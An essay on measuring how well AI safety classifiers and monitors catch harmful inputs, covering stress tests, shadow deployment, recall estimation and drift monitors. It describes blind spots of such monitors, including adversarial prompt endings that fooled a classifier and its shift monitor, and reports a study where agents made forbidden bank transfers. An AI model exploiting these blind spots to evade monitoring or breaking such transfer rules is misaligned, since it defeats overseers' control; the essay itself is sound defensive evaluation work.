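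A stress test is usually harder than real use in at least one respect, so its failure rate may be far too high. König and colleagues describe an example from privacy research, where experimenters often show a model private text many times instead of once. Their tests therefore tend to overestimate how much private text a model would reveal after ordinary training. In their review, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues also suggest adding a safety margin to benchmark failure rates and treating the original rates as lower bounds on the risk in deployment. This makes sense for a test that is easier than real use, but it doesn't suit stress tests. The operator has to find out whether her own test overestimates or underestimates the risk before she adds a margin.

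### A comparison with routine use

Researchers sometimes acknowledge that a stress test is harsher than normal use and then treat this as a finding. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tested whether language models break rules more often when they have tools. They gave two models requests to move money in a simulated bank that banned transfers above $1,000 and forbade splitting a payment to avoid the limit. The table shows how often each model broke the rules or tried to when it had a transfer tool:

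| Type of request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63% | 0% |
| Ambiguous wording | 85% | 76% |
| Arithmetic needed first | 82% | 57% |
| Claim of special authority | 44% | 26% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% |

The researchers state that these rates are higher than those "typically encountered during routine use", but they provide no deployment data and cite no source. The claim may well be true, since few real customers combine an emergency, an ambiguous request and a forbidden payment. Their own results only partly support it, because Llama broke the rules in 63% of baseline requests, more often than when a request claimed special authority or described an emergency.

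A bank could check the statement with its own records. Suppose every test request asked for a forbidden payment, while only 2% of real requests do. If the agent broke the rules in 63% of those forbidden requests, its overall rate would be about 1.3%. That would be much lower than any of Llama's rates in the table because of the mix of requests rather than the absence of pressure. The study has no data on the mix of real requests, so its deployment line should read "not estimated".

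### Rewriting two claims

The abstract of the same study also overstates its main result. It reports that both models complied perfectly without tools, that violations reached 85% with tools, and that tool access is a primary driver of misalignment. But a model without tools can't make a forbidden transfer, so its violation rate on that measure had to be zero. What the researchers could compare was the models' advice, and Mistral gave advice that broke the rules in up to 18% of cases, depending on the type of request. A more accurate version would be:

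In a simulated bank, Llama 3.1 70B broke or tried to break the transfer rules on 85% of ambiguous requests when it had a transfer tool. Without the tool, it could not make transfers, and it gave no advice that broke the rules. Mistral 7B gave rule-breaking advice in up to 18% of cases, depending on the type of request. We did not estimate rates in routine use.

This keeps the striking figure and the useful observation that a model can give compliant advice and then act against it, but it no longer suggests that 0% and 85% measure the same thing.

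The word "deployment" can also make a laboratory result sound broader than it is. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) describes a "deployment-time" safety system, meaning that it checks requests and answers while a small language model is running. In a controlled test, the accuracy of the final check fell from 96.0% to 69.5% when the researchers withheld information that earlier stages had gathered, which is good evidence that the final check depended on it. But accuracy combines misses and false alarms, so an operator with a different mix of safe and unsafe answers shouldn't expect the same 26.5-point drop.

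Excessive caution can hide a result just as effectively. Suppose the operator had written, "Longer schemas may affect performance, and results may vary in real-world settings." Nobody could disagree with this or act on it. She could write instead:

Adding related tools to lengthen schemas from 3,000 to 9,000 tokens lowered recall by 10 points (95% interval 4.6 to 15.4) on 200 constructed harmful calls. We don't know how much this change lowers recall on real attacks.

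A colleague with a similar system now knows which test to run, and a critic knows which result to try to reproduce. The uncertainty applies only to the claim the operator couldn't test.

### When real data are private or too expensive

Many researchers can't get real inputs. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who had developed AI safety benchmarks. One, an academic working on mental health, said that updating his benchmark would require new data that was hard to obtain. Only one of the five regularly updated a published benchmark. Those in industry described internal evaluations that draw on user logs, user feedback and deliberate attempts to cause failures. Five people recruited largely through professional contacts can't represent the field, but the difference between academia and industry is plausible. Privacy is a much better reason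 for an outside researcher to lack real data than for an operator who already processes the calls.

The operator also needs less private material than the objection implies. She can record schema lengths, tool counts and formats without keeping the text of any call. She can also run the classifier on real calls inside her own system and publish only how many it catches. Kirgis and colleagues recommend removing identifying details from the logs and giving independent evaluators controlled access to them.

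Removing details may change a classifier's verdict, especially if obvious placeholders replace names and account numbers. The operator can measure this by making the same replacements in her constructed calls and counting how many verdicts change.

Reading time is a stronger objection, at least for harmful calls. If one call in 1,000 is harmful, finding 40 by reading random calls would mean reading about 40,000, which would take nearly 670 hours at one minute each. Collecting harmful calls from past incidents and attacks by hired testers takes much less reading, but those calls aren't a random sample of what attackers send. A prediction that succeeds on them is therefore weaker evidence than one that succeeds on randomly chosen calls, and the operator should report where the calls came from.

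If she can't afford even that, she can still complete the first four lines of her report and enter "not estimated" on the fifth. She may not need the fifth line to act. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar dilemma for governments, which risk adopting ineffective measures if they act too early and leaving people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. For the operator, whether to act now depends largely on the price of the remedy. Removing unused tools from a catalogue costs little, so the 26 lost calls may be reason enough to do it. Replacing the classifier is expensive, so she should first find the money for some real calls.

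## How can the estimate be checked once the classifier is in use?

Once a classifier is in use, real inputs provide much better evidence about false alarms than about misses. Suppose the classifier flags 2,000 of 1,000,000 inputs. Even if every flag were wrong, the false alarm rate would be only about 0.2%, so the operator has a useful upper limit on that rate before anyone reads the inputs. The flag count gives no useful limit on misses, which are among the other 998,000 inputs.

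Companies therefore tend to publish only the false alarm rate on real traffic, which they can measure. StackOne, which connects AI agents to business software, sells a classifier that looks for planted instructions. Dingeto reports in *Detection Isn't the Hard Part* that the classifier's false alarm rate on 940 harmless records from real products fell from about 7% to 0.2%. Part of the improvement came from a filter that removes about 45% of the fields before the classifier reads them. Such a filter could also keep the classifier from seeing some attacks, but the post gives no miss rate on real traffic.

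### Running a classifier silently

Before a new classifier affects anyone, an operator can measure its false alarms by running it silently, also called shadow deployment. Software copies each live input to the new classifier and records the verdict, while the existing system still decides what happens.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports how often an Anthropic system flagged real traffic. The system blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a guard model, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether those exchanges are flagged. On traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between December 1, 2025 and January 1, 2026, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Some of those flags may have been correct, so 0.05% is an upper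 limit on the share of traffic that the system would have refused by mistake.

Silent running can't show whether the software acts properly on a verdict. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier Anthropic trial in which a software fault let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Silent running also can't show how users will respond once the classifier starts refusing their requests.

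### What Anthropic's refusal rates leave out

Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers on examples that a language model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. When they applied a version aimed at chemical weapons to 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Because of sampling error alone, the true increase could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 points. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry, so the average understates the effect on chemists.

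The paper's best-known evidence of resistance to attack comes from an earlier prototype, which refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it. The later version, with the 0.38-point increase in refusals, faced only automated attacks and blocked about 95% of them. A reader therefore can't credit one version with both the prototype's record against human attackers and the later version's low refusal rate.

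Cunningham and colleagues report both kinds of result for each of four systems:

| System | Production traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found by testers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for inputs and outputs | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads both together | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| A probe, then a probe and guard model together | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

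Most of the apparent improvement in the paper's comparison, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05% for the last system, must come from something other than the new design, because the researchers' own version of the 2025 design (the first row) refused only 0.073%. The other causes could include different training, thresholds, traffic or ways of counting.

A serious weakness is a method of attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. If one such method spread, it could get thousands of harmful requests past the system, so the last column isn't a miss rate. The counts are also too small to rank the last three systems. Neither paper estimates how many harmful requests got through in production.

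### Why labelled flags don't give recall

Suppose reviewers read 500 of the operator's 2,000 flagged inputs, chosen at random, and judge 200 to be harmful. She can estimate that 800 of the 2,000 are harmful, and that the other 1,200 are false alarms. If $M$ is the number of harmful inputs that the classifier missed, its recall is

$$\frac{800}{800+M}$$

which is 100% if $M$ is zero and 10% if $M$ is 7,200. Reading the remaining 1,500 flags would make the 800 more precise but wouldn't say anything about $M$.

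Labelled flags are enough to compare two classifiers' recall on the same traffic. If a new classifier running silently catches 880 harmful inputs and the current one catches 800, the new one's recall is 1.1 times as high. The actual recall is still unknown, and the increase could be from 80% to 88% or from 10% to 11%.

The current classifier's recall can be estimated from its overlap with the new one. If it caught 704 of the 880 inputs that the new one caught, its recall on those inputs is 80%. That figure is probably too high for harmful inputs in general, because inputs that one classifier catches are usually easier for the other as well. Using a second classifier that works differently reduces the overestimate. Cunningham and colleagues found that two guard models ranked attacks more similarly than a probe and a guard model did, so a probe would be a better check on a guard model than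 a second guard model.

### Reading the unflagged inputs

To estimate $M$, reviewers have to read inputs that the classifier let through. Suppose they read a random 5,000 of the 998,000 and find one harmful input. The estimated number of misses is then 998,000/5,000, or about 200, and the estimated recall is 800/1,000, or 80%.

Finding one harmful input in a sample of 5,000 is consistent with about 5 to 1,100 misses at the 95% confidence level, so recall could be between about 42% and 99%. The uncertainty in the 800 harmful inputs caught changes the estimate only to between 78% and 82%. The estimate would have been 100% if the reviewers had found no harmful inputs, and 67% if they had found two. A single labelling mistake could therefore create or erase all the evidence of misses. Even if exactly 200 harmful inputs got through, a sample of 5,000 would contain none of them 37% of the time.

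Reading more unflagged inputs narrows the range, but slowly. If reviewers read 100,000 of them and found 20 harmful ones, the range would narrow to between 72% and 87%. At one minute per input, that would take nearly 1,700 hours.

### Reading more where misses are likely

The operator can learn more from 5,000 readings by concentrating them where she expects misses, such as on inputs that scored just below the threshold. In Anthropic's two-stage system, for example, reviewers could concentrate on the roughly 5.45% of traffic that the probe flagged but the final score cleared. She can also use stress test results to choose what to read. If recall fell on long inputs in the test, she should read more of the long inputs, even though she doesn't trust the size of the fall.

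She divides the unflagged inputs into groups and gives each harmful input a weight, equal to the number of inputs in its group divided by the number that reviewers read. These results are invented:

| Unflagged inputs | Total | Read | Harmful | Weight | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores just below the threshold | 20,000 | 2,000 | 12 | 10 | 120 |
| Long inputs with low scores | 30,000 | 1,500 | 3 | 20 | 60 |
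| All others | 948,000 | 1,500 | 0 | 632 | 0 |

The estimated recall is 800/980, or 82%. Without the weights, she would treat 15 harmful inputs in 5,000 as typical of all unflagged traffic and estimate a recall of 21%.

If the last group, the low-scoring short inputs, contains no misses, the 95% range is about 74% to 90%. That is much narrower than before, largely because of this assumption. But reading 1,500 of these inputs and finding them all harmless is weak evidence for it. By the rule of three, the group could still contain about 1,900 misses, which would lower recall to 28%.

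That assumption fails when a classifier is confidently wrong, as the toxicity classifier was after researchers added noise to its embeddings. Its misses then have low scores, so a sample concentrated near the threshold contains few of them. One harmful input found in the last group would add 632 estimated misses and cut the estimated recall to 50%. The operator should spend part of her budget on ordinary low-scoring inputs. If her reviewers read 10,000 of them and found none harmful, the lower limit would rise from 28% to about 63%.

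### Watching for a change in the inputs

Labels arrive slowly, so some methods monitor changes in traffic using only the classifier's scores. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested one such method on four classifiers, including Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma.

The monitor stores a set of reference scores from harmless inputs and compares them with the most recent 100 or 200 scores. For every possible score $x$, it calculates the share of recent inputs that scored $x$ or less, $\hat F_w(x)$, and the same share for the reference inputs, $\hat F_{\text{ref}}(x)$. The largest gap is

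$$D_w=\sup_x\left|\hat F_w(x)-\hat F_{\text{ref}}(x)\right|$$

and the monitor raises an alarm when $D_w$ exceeds a limit. Leong set the limit using 50 streams of harmless inputs, so that only about 3% of them would have exceeded it.

Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a new kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or real jailbreaks. In 694 of 800 runs (86.8%), the monitor raised its first alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream with no change. With a window of 100, it detected the change after about 40 inputs on average. The other 106 runs failed because the monitor raised an alarm before the change or on the unchanged stream.

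False alarm rates for the four classifiers ranged from 2.0% to 9.5% per stream of 500 inputs, which would be a nuisance in practice. An operator with 10,000 calls a day has 20 such streams. If each behaved like a test stream, the operator would get about 0.4 to 1.9 false alarms a day.

Ordinary variety in harmless traffic can also raise the false-positive rate. One classifier's rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% on a mixture of harmless chat, code and creative writing, then fell to 2.6% after Leong reset the threshold using the same kind of mixture. Operators should therefore set the threshold using their own traffic.

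The study provides little evidence about long inputs because the software cut every text to its first 1,000 characters. In 200 of the 300 long examples, the classifiers received only the harmless text around the harmful passage.

### What an alarm doesn't measure

Detecting a shift in scores doesn't show the classifier's new error rate. In Leong's tests, most of the new inputs were harmful and the reference inputs were harmless, so even a classifier that correctly gave the harmful inputs high scores would set off the monitor. Leong states that the tests measure whether the monitor detects a constructed change in scores, rather than a loss of accuracy.

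The monitor can also stay quiet while recall collapses. If $\pi$ is the harmful share of traffic, and $F_1$ and $F_0$ are the cumulative score curves for harmful and harmless inputs, the curve for all traffic is

$$F(x)=\pi F_1(x)+(1-\pi)F_0(x)$$

Recall depends only on $F_1$, but the monitor tracks $F$. If attackers change their methods and nothing else changes, $F$ can't move by more than $\pi$, the share of inputs that are harmful. In the operator's traffic, that share is about 1,000 in a million, so $F$ can move by at most about 0.001. In one of Leong's tests, the alarm required a gap of 0.187. Leong also found that about 20% of inputs had to be of the new kind before the monitor detected the change at least 80% of the time.

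Attacks that succeed are especially hard for the monitor to detect, because they receive the same low scores as harmless text. Leong tested this using 22 harmful prompts with endings computed to fool one classifier, and that classifier's monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs.

Counting flags over a longer period is more sensitive. If the operator's recall fell from 80% to zero, her flags would drop from 2,000 to 1,200 per million inputs, which she would notice. The same drop would occur if all the attackers left, so she would still have to read unflagged inputs to tell which had happened.

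After an alarm, Leong also tried to adapt the classifiers without new labels, by giving more weight to older labelled cases that resembled the new inputs. For three of the four classifiers, the software could separate old inputs from new ones so completely that it gave every older case the same minimum weight. The reweighting therefore had no effect, and no error message appeared. Simplifying the embeddings helped the two classifiers Leong retested, but only on one kind of shift.

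### Comparing forecasts with production

Developers have published a few comparisons of pre-release estimates with rates measured in use. Anthropic's researchers set some thresholds to produce a given refusal rate on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, so those thresholds amount to forecasts of the refusal rate in use.

| Comparison | What it concerns | Estimate before release | Result in production |
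|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Classifier, refusals | At most 0.5 points more | 0.38 points more |
| Cunningham and colleagues, separate classifiers | Classifier, refusals | 0.1% | 0.073% |
| Cunningham and colleagues, single classifier | Classifier, refusals | 0.1% | 0.038% |
| Sheahan and Carroll (2026) | Chat models, 19 kinds of misbehaviour | Rates on WildChat | 95% of estimates within a factor of about 11 |

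The same 0.1% estimate was too high by a factor of 1.4 for one Anthropic system and 2.6 for the other. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but it concerns only refusals. None of these comparisons tests a forecast of a classifier's miss rate.

The last row comes from *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, in which Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, which WildChat's mostly short chats represent poorly. Forecasts based on public chats may therefore be unreliable for classifiers that monitor agents.

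In OpenAI's study of simulated deployments, which also concerns models, Williams and colleagues fixed their grading instructions before release and used the same ones afterwards, so a change in grading standards couldn't be mistaken for a forecasting error. They also found that misbehaviour rates often varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, though changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this. A rate from a single week, such as the first-week refusal rates that Cunningham and colleagues compare, may therefore not last.

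Williams and colleagues also corrected a copying error. They had recorded an earlier model's rate for one category as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. After the correction, their simulation did slightly worse on average than a no-change forecast, rather than slightly better, though neither difference was distinguishable from chance.

An operator can detect an error in a predicted flag rate much more easily than an error in predicted recall. Suppose she predicted 1,500 flags per million inputs and a recall of 82%. She then observes 2,000 flags per million. Chance would move that count by only about 90, so her first prediction was clearly wrong. She also estimates recall at 80%, with a range of 42% to 99%. That result is consistent with her prediction of 82%, but it would also have been consistent with a prediction of 50%.

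Production data therefore can't replace stress tests for rare, serious misses. For models, OpenAI similarly recommends traditional evaluations for rare but severe risks and simulated deployment for risks likely to appear in ordinary traffic.

### When to run a new stress test

Some observations should prompt the operator to test again, and most of them require few labels or none:

| Observation | What to test |
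|---|---|
| Inputs longer than any she has tested become common. | The same cases at the new lengths. |
| Somebody changes the classifier, its prompt, a filter that runs before it, or the model whose activations a probe reads. | All the existing cases again. |
| The flag count leaves its predicted range, or the shift monitor keeps raising alarms. | The new tool, language or format behind the change, once somebody has read a sample of recent inputs to identify it. |
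| Several confirmed misses share a trait. | Pairs of inputs with and without that trait. |
| The software cuts more inputs short or fails to read more answers. | The input limit and the answer format. |

A classifier's failure to return a score is easy to overlook. Leong gave three reasoning models, which write hidden working before they answer, a limit of 16 tokens each. None returned a valid score for any of 100 prompts, because the working used up the limit. Software that replaces an empty answer with a default score would hide the failure, so the operator should count empty answers separately.

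She should also repeat the test on a fixed schedule, because attackers can change their methods without causing any of these signs. Cunningham and colleagues recommend regular attacks by human testers, since a team that relies only on synthetic tests may fit its classifier too closely to them. Each round needs some new attacks, because the developers may already have trained the classifier on the old ones.
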